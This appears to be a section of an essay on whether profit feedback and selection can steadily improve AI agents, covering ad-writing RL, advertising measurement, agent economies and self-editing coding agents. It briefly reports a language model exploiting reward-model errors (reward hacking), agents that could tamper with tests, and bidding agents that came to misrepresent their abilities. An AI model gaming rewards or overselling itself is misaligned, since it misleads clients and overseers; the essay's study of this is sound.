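The best-documented success is a language model that writes advertisements. Facebook has a tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. When Meta launched it in November 2023, the tool used a small language model trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues then trained a new version, AdLlama, on how past ads had performed (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

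Clicks depend on an ad's picture, product and audience as well as its words, but advertisers had long been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, which kept everything else constant. Jiang and colleagues took texts with at least 2,000 views each and built about 7 million pairs that differed only in wording. In each pair, they marked the text with more clicks per view as the winner.

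They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The probability that text 1 beats text 2 is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. The researchers also tried a model that predicts click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

The final reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was low partly because many of the recorded winners had probably just been lucky. At a click rate of 3%, 2,000 views bring about 60 clicks, give or take 8. A text that is really 5% better than another would therefore have the higher measured click rate only about 61% of the time. Such a weak signal can still be useful with 7 million examples.

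In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring text more likely. The full objective was

score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The β term keeps the model from drifting too far from normal writing. Jiang and colleagues added the α term because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Facebook's users saw none of these practice ads, so AdLlama's only feedback on them came from a model of what people had clicked on before.

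Meta then ran a ten-week test on 34,849 American advertisers, from February to April 2024. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest an improved imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view (p = 0.03), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. They also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, although the number of ads didn't change, so they seem to have preferred its suggestions.

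This is good evidence that feedback from customers can improve a language model's work, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Comparing total clicks and views without adjusting for advertisers' past click rates gives a gain of 13%.

Part of the gain in clicks may come from the number of ad variations rather than better wording. Facebook favours the variations that attract the most clicks, so advertisers who supply more variations give it more to choose from. Some clicks may also have been taken from other advertisers, in which case the gain would shrink if everyone used AdLlama.

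Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That is true only if the additional clicks led to purchases about as often as the others, and they didn't measure purchases. They acknowledge that the real goal is purchases per view. They say they used clicks because purchases are so rare that their rate is "a far noisier metric". For example, if 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, the 2,000 views that bring 60 clicks bring about one sale.

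### How noisy sales are

Profit is even harder to learn from than a count of purchases. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. The data were about the best an advertiser could hope for, since most of the experiments reached millions of customers, a random process decided who could see the ads, and the researchers could match people to their purchases. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even could easily have lost nearly half its cost or earned a 50% profit.

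The working version of the study, Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, explains why with figures from a typical retail campaign:

- The ads cost $0.14 per person.
- During the campaign, the average person spends $7 at the retailer. The standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot.
- The retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit.

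For a 25% return, the ads must bring in 1.25 × $0.14 = $0.175 of gross profit per person, which takes $0.35 of extra sales. That would be a 5% increase in sales and a very successful campaign. With N people who see the ads and N who don't, the expected t-statistic is

t = √(N/2) × (difference in average sales) / (standard deviation of sales)

With a million people in each group, t = 707 × 0.35/75 = 3.3. With 100,000 in each, t is only 1.04, so the retailer would usually fail to detect the effect. The ads explain about 0.0005% of the variation in spending.

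A t-statistic of 3.3 shows only that the ads affected sales. To find out whether they made money, the retailer has to compare the increase in sales with the $0.28 needed to break even. The difference is $0.07, which lowers the t-statistic to 0.66 even with a million people in each group. Raising it to 2 would take about 9 million people in each group. To distinguish a 5% return from breaking even, the retailer would need about 460 million people in total, more than the population of the United States.

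Only three of the 25 actual experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could do so for a 10% return, which would have required the median retail experiment to be 61 times larger.

If companies can't tell whether their ads pay, economic selection can't do much to improve them. Lewis and Rao write that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise, and they found that similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts. A firm that wastes money on ads earns less, but because of the credit assignment problem, it can't tell that the ads are the cause. The problem is less serious for a new business that gets almost all its customers from one ad. Lewis and Rao caution that their results don't necessarily apply to small firms or new products.

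### Customers who would have bought anyway

Most advertisers don't run experiments on millions of people. Many instead compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, but platforms show ads to people who are already likely to buy. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each additional sale, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than other people, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect the ad needs to break even. Lewis and Rao also quote the president of comScore, a data company, who recommended this kind of comparison in 2008 and used it to report a 300% improvement.

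eBay made a similar mistake with search ads, according to Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. In a series of large experiments, they found that the true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. This makes sense, because someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably already on the way there and can click on the ordinary result instead.

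Suppose that 600 people search for a shop by name and click on its ad, and each click costs the shop $0.50. Sixty of them buy something, and each purchase earns the shop $20. The shop's records show $1,200 of profit for $300 of advertising, a return of 300%. If all 60 would have bought without the ad, the true return is −100%.

An automated bidder that learned from these records would spend more on ads for the shop's name, and more data of this kind would only increase its confidence in that choice. Correcting the error requires turning the ads off for a random group of people and comparing sales, as eBay's researchers did. A person has to think of that experiment or design an agent that can.

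### What a proxy leaves out

Choosing a proxy involves a trade-off between the amount of data available and how closely the proxy tracks profit. The table shows how much data each of two ad texts needs for an expected t-statistic of 2 if one is 5% more effective than the other. It assumes that 3% of views lead to a click and 2% of clicks lead to a purchase. The last row uses Lewis and Rao's retail campaign, where a text that is 5% more effective brings in less than two cents more per person.

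| What the advertiser compares | Data needed for each text | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 107,000 views | Whether people who click buy anything |
| Purchases after a click | 5.3 million views | Whether they would have bought anyway |
| All sales to people who were shown the ads | 147 million people | Effects after the test ends |

Clicks are about 50 times quicker to learn from than purchases, and learning from total sales is practically impossible. Developers therefore use clicks, so their models get better at attracting clicks, which may or may not increase the advertiser's profit.

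Even clicks can be too noisy to learn from. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write product titles for a large shopping platform. They trained it on 50,000 cases in which a machine-written title had attracted more clicks per view than the human-written one. In testing, the model's titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. Most products had received few views, so many of the winning titles in the training data had probably won by chance.

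The researchers then ran two identical tests side by side and gave full weight only to titles that won in both. They also gave more weight to larger wins and had the model imitate a wider range of good titles. The improved model's titles got 1.11% more clicks per view than human-written ones and raised revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. The rise in revenue is encouraging, but if advertisers pay by the click, the platform earns more from extra clicks even when they lead to no purchases.

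The platform's interests can also shape the proxy directly. Pinterest's network has two rewards, one of which is for spending more of the advertiser's budget. An advertiser with a good campaign wants this too, but one with a poor campaign would be better off keeping the money. Among campaigns that ended during the live test, Pinterest's revenue rose by an estimated 0.43% and the cost per click by 0.18%.

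Coding assistants involve a similar trade-off. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code within seconds, so a developer can collect this signal far faster than evidence about whether the finished software made money. But rewarding a model for the share of its suggestions that people accept would teach it to offer only closing brackets and other obvious text. Suppose the model instead gains three points for each accepted suggestion and loses one for each ignored one. If q is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

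3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

The model should then make any suggestion that has more than a 25% chance of being accepted, which is much closer to what programmers want. It still isn't penalized for an accepted line that causes a bug a month later. Developers can catch some of these errors by running tests, but there is no quick test for whether a click was worth paying for.

### Do repeated rounds keep paying?

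Profit feedback can produce steady improvement only if a model keeps getting better as it learns from its own results. AdLlama's test doesn't show whether this happens, because Jiang and colleagues trained the model once, on old data about human-written ads. They suggest repeating the process with results from the model's own ads, which would let it try new styles and follow changing tastes.

Within that single round, more training kept raising the reward model's scores, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The language model had started to exploit errors in the reward model, which AI researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues decided when to stop training by using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

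Even without reward hacking, a fixed proxy has diminishing returns. If scores and measured click rates follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the higher-scoring text in a pair wins with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 57% implies a correlation of about 0.22. On average, choosing the highest-scoring of 10 texts would raise the click rate by 0.34 standard deviations. Choosing from 100 texts would raise it by 0.55 and choosing from 1,000 by 0.71, so each tenfold increase in the number of texts adds less than the one before.

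New data in each round could correct the reward model's errors and restart progress, but smaller gains are harder to confirm. Meta needed almost 35,000 advertisers and ten weeks to detect a 6.7% gain, and the result was only just statistically significant. If a second round produced half the gain, an equally convincing test would need about 140,000 advertisers, and few companies other than the largest platforms could run a test that large.

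Pinterest's bidder comes closest to continuous learning. The company sets aside part of each campaign's budget for randomly chosen settings and regularly retrains the network on the latest results. The savings lasted at least two months, but Zhou and colleagues report only averages for the period, so it is unclear whether they grew. In a market that changes daily, regular retraining may be necessary just to preserve the original gain.

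Results from Taobao hint that improvements in bidding don't simply add up. Mou and colleagues compared their bidder with four earlier methods, published between 2020 and 2024, and it beat each of them by 3.0% to 3.4%. If each new method had built on the gains of the last, the lead over the oldest methods should have been much larger than the lead over the newest. However, the four tests apparently covered different groups of advertisers, and Mou and colleagues give no margins of error, so the results could obscure a modest trend. Each method was also a new design by researchers rather than an old bidder that had improved through experience.

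## Where better agents come from: inheritance, mutation and open-ended evolution

Selection works only on agents that already exist. The fifth premise therefore requires a steady supply of new agents that beat the current best, with gains that carry over to other tasks. Engineers supplied the new variants on advertising platforms. Some research projects have tried to have the agents produce them instead, in artificial economies and in programs that rewrite their own code.

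### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum built the Hayek machine, a program that contains an economy and is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its agents are simple rules that own money. Each rule has a condition and an action, such as moving a block from one stack to another. When several rules match the current situation, they bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid.

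These payments are a way to solve the credit assignment problem. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt the machine and tested it on a puzzle about copying a stack of coloured blocks. In one run, the rule that made the last of 11 moves paid the previous rule 35.80 for its turn and received the whole reward of 100. The previous rule had paid only 8.07 for its own turn, so it made a profit of 27.73 without getting any of the reward directly. Over many runs, these payments can carry money back to the rules that make even the earliest useful moves.

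A rule that became rich enough could create children, which were random, copied or mutated rules. It gave them some of its own money and received a share of their later profits. The machine taxed rules for the computing time they used and deleted any that stayed idle too long.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that their machine had found five rules that together could copy a stack of any height. Kwee and colleagues could not reproduce this. When they supplied the five rules by hand, the machine copied stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. When they also allowed the rules to have children without mutations, progress was much slower, probably because each new rule outbid the established ones on arrival. When the machine had to find the rules itself, it usually got stuck at five blocks.

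Their version differed from the original in a few ways, so this doesn't refute Baum and Durdanovic's result, but it does suggest that a market can reward a good set of rules without being able to find it. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), later researchers changed the auction so that the winner pays the second-highest bid, and proved that the market's equilibrium then gives the best possible policy. But the proof concerns how agents bid, and better bidding doesn't create rules that the market lacks.

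### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced Baum's rules with language-model agents. All the agents run the same model, whose parameters never change. They differ in their prompts, one of which tells the agent when to bid and the other what to do if it wins. The economy works as follows:

1. Each agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether it can help. Of those that can, the one with the highest bid acts.
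2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.
3. All agents pay rent from time to time. If an agent's wealth falls below zero, it is bankrupt and the system removes it.
4. A language model writes new prompts. It makes small changes to the prompts of wealthy agents and tries to correct the faults in those of bankrupt ones.

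The first time a new agent can bid, it bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it always gets at least one trial. Its bid never changes after that.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on MATH, a set of competition problems. They started with planners, executors and verifiers that could write only short outputs, so no agent could easily solve a whole problem alone. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, training on 100 problems raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The mean over all runs was 43.9%. The officially reported score for a single agent with the same model and no restrictions is 51.9%. The economy improved its agents, but on average they still scored lower than the single agent.

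Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy one at a time in a test on financial research. The average score fell from 52.5% for the full system to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without mutated copies of wealthy agents, and 26.0% without corrected versions of bankrupt ones. The test had only 20 questions, so removing auctions lowered the average by less than one question. The two larger losses came from cutting off a source of new agents, although choosing wealthy parents is also a form of selection.

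Their paper includes a theorem about selection. Suppose an agent bids b and receives V on average each time it wins, including the next agent's payment. Its wealth then changes by V − b per win. If b is greater than V, the agent eventually goes bankrupt. If b is far below V, a newcomer can outbid the agent and still make a profit. In the long run, the highest surviving bid, β, satisfies

V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*

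where V* is the value of the best possible agent for that situation and ε is the most by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals. The surviving bids therefore reveal what the best agent is worth, even though no agent ever adjusts its own bid.

The proof assumes stationary payoffs, meaning that the same situation keeps returning with the same average rewards. This is a strict version of the third premise, and it fails for trading firms, whose edges fade. The proof also assumes that whenever the market falls more than ε short, a nearly optimal newcomer has some chance of appearing. This is most of the fifth premise. The theorem gives a good reason to think that a market will keep a better agent once one arrives, but it assumes that one will arrive.

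### Selection and mutation bias

The geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes made during copying. Let z be an agent's score, w the number of descendants it leaves (counting itself if it survives), and Δz the average difference between its descendants' scores and its own. Then

change in average score = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, and it is positive if agents with higher scores leave more descendants. The second is the effect of mutation.

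Suppose half the agents score 40 and half score 60, and each agent that scores 60 leaves two descendants while the others leave none. Selection raises the average from 50 to 60. If rewriting the prompts also adds 5 points to each descendant, the new average is 65. All the agents now have the same score, so selection can't raise the average further until mutation makes their scores differ again.

Random mutations to a working program usually do harm. A language model's changes aren't random, because training makes it more likely to produce instructions that look useful. Its rewrites may therefore shift a population of agents in some direction even without selection. This effect, called mutation bias, makes it easy to overestimate the effect of selection.

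Pilgrim and colleagues ran arithmetic markets in which accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money and fell to 10% when words cost money. They also ran a control without selection, in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random agents. They told the rewriting model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to vary the prompt, without mentioning accuracy or cost.

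Accuracy in the control still rose from 38% to 67%. The p-value for this change is 0.039 on its own but 0.117 after correcting for the paper's 12 tests, so the rise could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because a model asked to vary a short prompt tends to elaborate on it. Longer prompts may then lead agents to write out their working, which helps them multiply five-digit numbers. Average output in the control rose from 310 tokens to 383, although this wasn't significant either.

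The control ended 27 points below the market that fined errors (p = 0.041), so rewriting might explain about half of that market's 57-point rise. But by the last round, the control's prompts were on average about 2.4 rewrites away from the founders' prompts, compared with about 0.9 in the market. If the effect is proportional to the number of rewrites, it accounts for only 11 of the 57 points. A reasonable range is therefore a fifth to a half of the rise, if the bias exists at all.

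In the market that charged for words, selection overcame any such bias. Accuracy and output length had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so removing wordy agents also removed accurate ones. The market also lost most of its variety. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, while the control still had descendants of 6.7 founders on average.

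Sonnet 4.6 could already multiply large numbers if it wrote out the steps. The first market produced prompts that got it to do so, but the model didn't learn any arithmetic in either market. Accuracy in the first market reached 94%, which left little room for further improvement. For a population to improve steadily, its mutation operator has to keep producing useful changes.

### Evolution that settles down

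Researchers call a process open-ended if it never runs out in this way. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer who sees a series of artifacts, such as programs or strategies, and tries to predict the next ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The process is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

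- It is novel. For any t and any later T, there is an even later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T), so an observer who stops watching will be more and more surprised.
- It is learnable. If t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T), so seeing more of the history makes artifact T easier to predict.

A ticking clock is learnable but not novel. Static on a screen is unpredictable, and watching more of it doesn't make it easier to predict. The same is true of an unskilled trader's profits.

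The definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its games start to surprise an average player fairly early in training, and later become so strange that the player can't learn from them. An expert could learn from them for longer.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to artificial life, where researchers wanted to reproduce the endless inventiveness of biological evolution in a computer. Thomas Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, was an early success. Ray filled a computer's memory with copies of a self-copying program 80 instructions long. Copying errors produced variants, and the system deleted old or faulty programs when memory ran out. Parasites soon appeared that were only 45 instructions long because they used their neighbours' copying code. Resistant hosts followed, and then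 programs that exploited the parasites. But new strategies eventually stopped appearing, and later changes were mostly small refinements. Tierra rewarded only survival and copying, and short programs copied faster, so many became shorter.

Avida, a later system, gives programs extra computing time for solving logic problems. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. The populations that evolved it had built on simpler functions. Avida levels off too, because once a population can perform every function on the list, it can earn more computing time only by performing them more efficiently.

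### When rewarding the goal blocks the way

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took this argument further with novelty search. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One version of the search selected robots that finished close to the exit. The other ignored the exit and selected robots that finished somewhere previous robots had not. In a maze with tempting dead ends, the search for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the search for novelty in 39 of 40. A score based on distance to the exit penalises a robot for moving away from it, even when the robot must do that to get around a wall.

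A business can face the same problem. If developing a much better agent requires going through several versions that lose money, economic selection will remove each of them. An agent with $600 and a daily bill can't explore for long. Outside investors can pay for the exploration, but then selection depends on somebody's judgement about future profits instead of on actual profits.

Novelty alone isn't a good substitute. It works in a small maze because the robot soon runs out of new dead ends. If the outer wall has a gap, the robot can keep finding new places forever by wandering away from the maze. Unlike the simple distance score, markets often pay for the stepping stones. Gamers paid for better graphics processors for years before anyone used them to train large AI models. In this respect, an economy with many kinds of customers resembles Avida with all nine rewards, while a contest with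 one prize is more like the version in which nothing evolved.

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, creates new problems along with the agents that solve them. It generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, keeps only courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tries walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses that the researchers could not solve by training on them directly. One walker shuffled along flat ground on one knee. After moving to a course with stumps, its descendant learned to stand up, and then did better on flat ground too. However, POET could build courses from only a few kinds of obstacle, so it could not keep creating new kinds of problem.

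### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models provide a much more capable mutation operator. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the evolving agents are programs that write code. Each consists of a language model and the tools, instructions and workflow that control how the model is used. The system keeps the model fixed and changes the rest. It chooses a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. A model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes by editing its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on coding problems.

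All children that can still edit code join the archive, including those with low scores, because a poor agent may later lead to a better one. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a similar rise, from 17% to 53%, for SICA, another self-editing agent.

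Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to find the source of its improvement. If the agents had learned from the failures they saw, each edit should have been especially likely to fix the task that prompted it. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed that task, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, for an average gain of 1.1 points.

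Most of the remaining improvement came from selection. In a version that always edited the newest working agent, without choosing by score, the best result in 80 rounds was 23.3%. Rong He also simulated the main run with edits that had an average effect of zero. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result. Selection among edits that didn't help on average would therefore have been enough to produce that result, though the simulation can't rule out other causes.

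This strongly supports the idea that selection can improve agents without much understanding. Selection worked here because the scores were reliable. The edits' measured effects had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and Rong He estimates that random variation between tests had a standard deviation of at most 3.3. Because variances add, real differences between the edits made up at least 79% of the variance, so an edit that scored above average would be expected to keep about 79% of its lead over the average in a new test. For the DXAP trading agents, the same calculation gave 9%, even on generous assumptions.

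The gains showed little sign of compounding. Agents with higher scores did not make better edits, and the average gain per edit fell as the run went on. Self-editing did produce working children more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The archive and the method of choosing parents were fixed, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* points to later systems, such as Hyperagents, that let agents change the improvement procedure itself.

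### From 810 tests to none

Newer systems need far fewer tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by how well their descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on HGM by letting an agent also learn from comparing its attempts at several tasks, or from comparing its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents ELITE, a system that uses no task scores.

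| System | Language model | Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Task attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 10 or more per working agent |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 200 |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 200 |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 200 |
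| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 200 |
| Darwin, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 810 |
| HGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 88.3% | 800 |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | 0 |

The 2026 results use sets of 60 tasks, so Mendel's five-point lead over HGM on SWE-bench Verified amounts to three tasks. Scores are comparable only between rows with the same model and benchmark.

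In each round, ELITE proposes seven improvements to the current agent and builds each one as a separate program. The language model reads the seven programs, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. Simple automatic checks test whether the new agent runs and can use its tools. If it fails, ELITE keeps the old agent.

Ren and colleagues later tested the agents from one of the runs. Of the seven variants built for the first accepted update, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0%, and the seventh was broken and scored 3.3%. Even counting the broken one, the average edit helped considerably. In Price's terms, most of the improvement now came from mutation rather than selection. The most likely reason is that the models writing the edits had become much better since the original Darwin runs, although the starting agent was also simple enough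 that some improvements were easy to find.

The combined agent scored 81.7% after the first accepted update, and the next four added only 5 points. Without the automatic checks, the final agents averaged 59.4%, slightly worse than the agent they started from.

ELITE's results are evidence against the need for profit feedback. If a good model can improve an agent by reading its code, the agent's earnings aren't needed to guide improvements. The earnings may still pay for the computing, but a run costs only about $8.

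### Cheap, repeatable and honest scores

The systems that did learn from scores had an unusually good way of scoring agents. Attempts at coding tasks are cheap. The HGM run on SWE-bench Pro cost about $30 for 800 attempts, or less than four cents each, including the cost of writing the new agents. Old and new versions of an agent can also be compared on the same problems. And tests check whether the code works, so an agent that can't tamper with them can't raise its score by describing its work more persuasively.

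Most markets are worse on all three counts. Suppose a new version of an agent completes 70% of its tasks instead of 60%. Confirming this with a t-statistic of 2 takes about 180 attempts per version, which would cost around $14 in total at HGM's prices. An agent that sells this kind of work to ten clients a month would need a year and a half to test each version, and each client would bring a different job.

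Customers can't always tell good work from bad. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which language-model agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each round of competition. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

Blockchain arbitrage has scores that are fast, easy to obtain and fairly accurate, and advertising platforms can pool enough clicks to get useful scores. Both produced measurable improvement, mostly in the narrow skill that their scores measured. Markets also supply new problems, because customers keep wanting new things. A benchmark lacks that supply. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, an agent solved 55 of its 60 benchmark tasks, which leaves very little to select for. A firm can get the benefits of both markets and benchmarks by turning customers' complaints into automatic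 tests, but then the improvement depends on whoever writes the tests.

### Whether the gains transfer

An agent may score higher on a benchmark by adapting to that benchmark's quirks. Researchers check for this by stopping the evolution and testing the final agent on problems that were not used during evolution.

| System | Where it evolved | Gain there | Gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
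| Darwin | SWE-bench Pro | 26.7 points | −0.7 (Verified), −1.3 (Polyglot) |
| HGM | SWE-bench Pro | 28.3 points | 1.3 (Verified), 0.7 (Polyglot) |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro | 25.6 points | 9.3 (Verified), 5.3 (Polyglot) |
| HGM | Polyglot | 27.1 points | −3.4 (Pro), 1.6 (Multilingual) |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 42.4 points | 10.0 (Pro), 13.3 (Multilingual) |

The agents in the first three rows used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Darwin and HGM gained more than 25 points where they evolved and almost nothing elsewhere, much like a trading strategy that works only on the data used to choose it. The contrast was weaker with Qwen-3.7-Plus, where HGM gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Polyglot.

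Ren and colleagues also tried choosing the best of ELITE's seven variants by score instead of combining them. This version scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 85.6% for the standard system, but did 3 points worse on SWE-bench Verified and 7 points worse on Polyglot. They ran it only once, so the differences are uncertain, but they fit the idea that selecting hard on one score favours agents suited to it. A market with one dominant customer could have the same effect.

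Improvements can also carry over to a different model. Liu and colleagues ran an agent program that had evolved with a Qwen model on DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead. It scored 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 45.0% for the original program on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ELITE also improved an established agent program that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 by 11.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, 8 on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

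All of these tests involve coding, but Economy of Minds offers a hint of broader transfer. In its science experiment, one executor's prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the equations. Problems in cosmology, chemistry and pharmacology had shaped the prompt before the executor's descendants used it on a spectroscopy problem. Qi and colleagues don't claim that any particular check caused a correct answer, and the population's average accuracy was still only 8.5%.

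This kind of improvement may also be limited. Rong He had a small model revise its own instructions over eight steps. When the instructions contained a deliberate mistake, an order to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, the revisions raised accuracy on unseen questions by 14.5 points. Without the mistake, they raised it by 0.4 points. Larger models with more complicated tools have more faults to correct, but they too can run out of ones that a better prompt or program would fix.

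A new language model can raise that limit. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the same starting program scored 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro with Qwen-3.7-Plus and 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That 26.7-point difference equals the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain from 810 task attempts.

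## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

A forecast that agents will improve by earning money depends on a profit loop, in which an agent acts, makes or loses money, and changes or is replaced as a result. Five questions help estimate how fast such a loop can work.

1. How many outcomes arrive in a year? Only independent ones count.
2. How noisy is each outcome?
3. How long does an edge last, compared with the time needed to confirm it?
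4. What pays besides capability?
5. Who can pool the data?

The first two combine into a formula. Let d be the size of an improvement, measured in standard deviations of a single outcome. A common standard for comparing two versions of an agent is 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). This takes about 16/d² outcomes per version, or 31/d² for both. A loop with N outcomes a year can therefore confirm about

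N d² / 31

improvements a year, one after another. Doubling the number of outcomes doubles the rate, but halving the size of the improvements cuts it by three-quarters.

The table applies the questions to five kinds of work. Most entries are rough estimates for a single agent or firm.

| Profit loop | Outcomes a year | Noise | Life of an edge | What else pays | Who can pool data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
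| Stock picking | 250 daily returns | Very high | Half-life of about nine years for published predictors | Holding shares in a rising market | Firms with many strategies |
| Blockchain arbitrage | Hundreds of thousands of trades | Low | Often months | Deals with block builders | Each operator, and partly its rivals, since trades are public |
| Advertising | Up to millions of clicks, far fewer sales | Moderate for clicks, extreme for profit | At least two months in Pinterest's case | Reaching people who would have bought anyway | The platform |
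| Freelance work | 1,800 jobs, at five a day | Moderate | Unknown, perhaps until rivals get the same model | Overselling in bids | The marketplace or the agent's developer |
| Running a company | 12 monthly accounts | High | Possibly years | Capital, contacts and weak competitors | Investors with many similar companies |

Arbitrage has the best feedback, but it rewards a narrow skill. Running a company draws on the widest range of abilities but provides the fewest outcomes to learn from. An agent running a company can also learn from smaller events, such as complaints, but it then faces the credit assignment problem.

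### One agent or a thousand

Suppose that clients accept and pay for 55% of the jobs done by one version of a freelance agent and 50% of those done by another. The number of jobs each version needs to show the difference is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. At five jobs a day, two agents working side by side need about ten months. That is about four times the 400 bets in the earlier betting example, because here both rates are unknown and the test has higher power.

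A developer with a thousand such agents could run each version on half of them. Together the agents would complete 5,000 jobs a day, so the comparison would take about 15 hours.

The developer could switch all thousand agents to the better version on the second day, but bankruptcy would take much longer to remove the worse one. Suppose an accepted job pays $10 and every attempt costs $5.25. The better version then earns an average of 25 cents per attempt, and the worse version loses 25 cents. If each agent starts with $100, the worse one lasts about 80 days on average. The better one takes about as long to earn the $100 it needs to fund a copy, and has a 13% chance of eventually going broke through bad luck. If each starts with $600, the better agent is almost certain to survive, but the worse one lasts about 16 months.

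The gap is wider for smaller improvements. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 39,000 jobs per version, which is 16 days of work for the thousand agents and more than 21 years for two agents on their own.

Pooling works only if the developer assigns similar jobs to the two versions at random. Fast testing also produces more false positives. The developer could run about 585 of the 15-hour comparisons a year, and even if none of the new versions were better, about 15 would still pass by chance. The developer would also need to come up with 585 changes worth testing.

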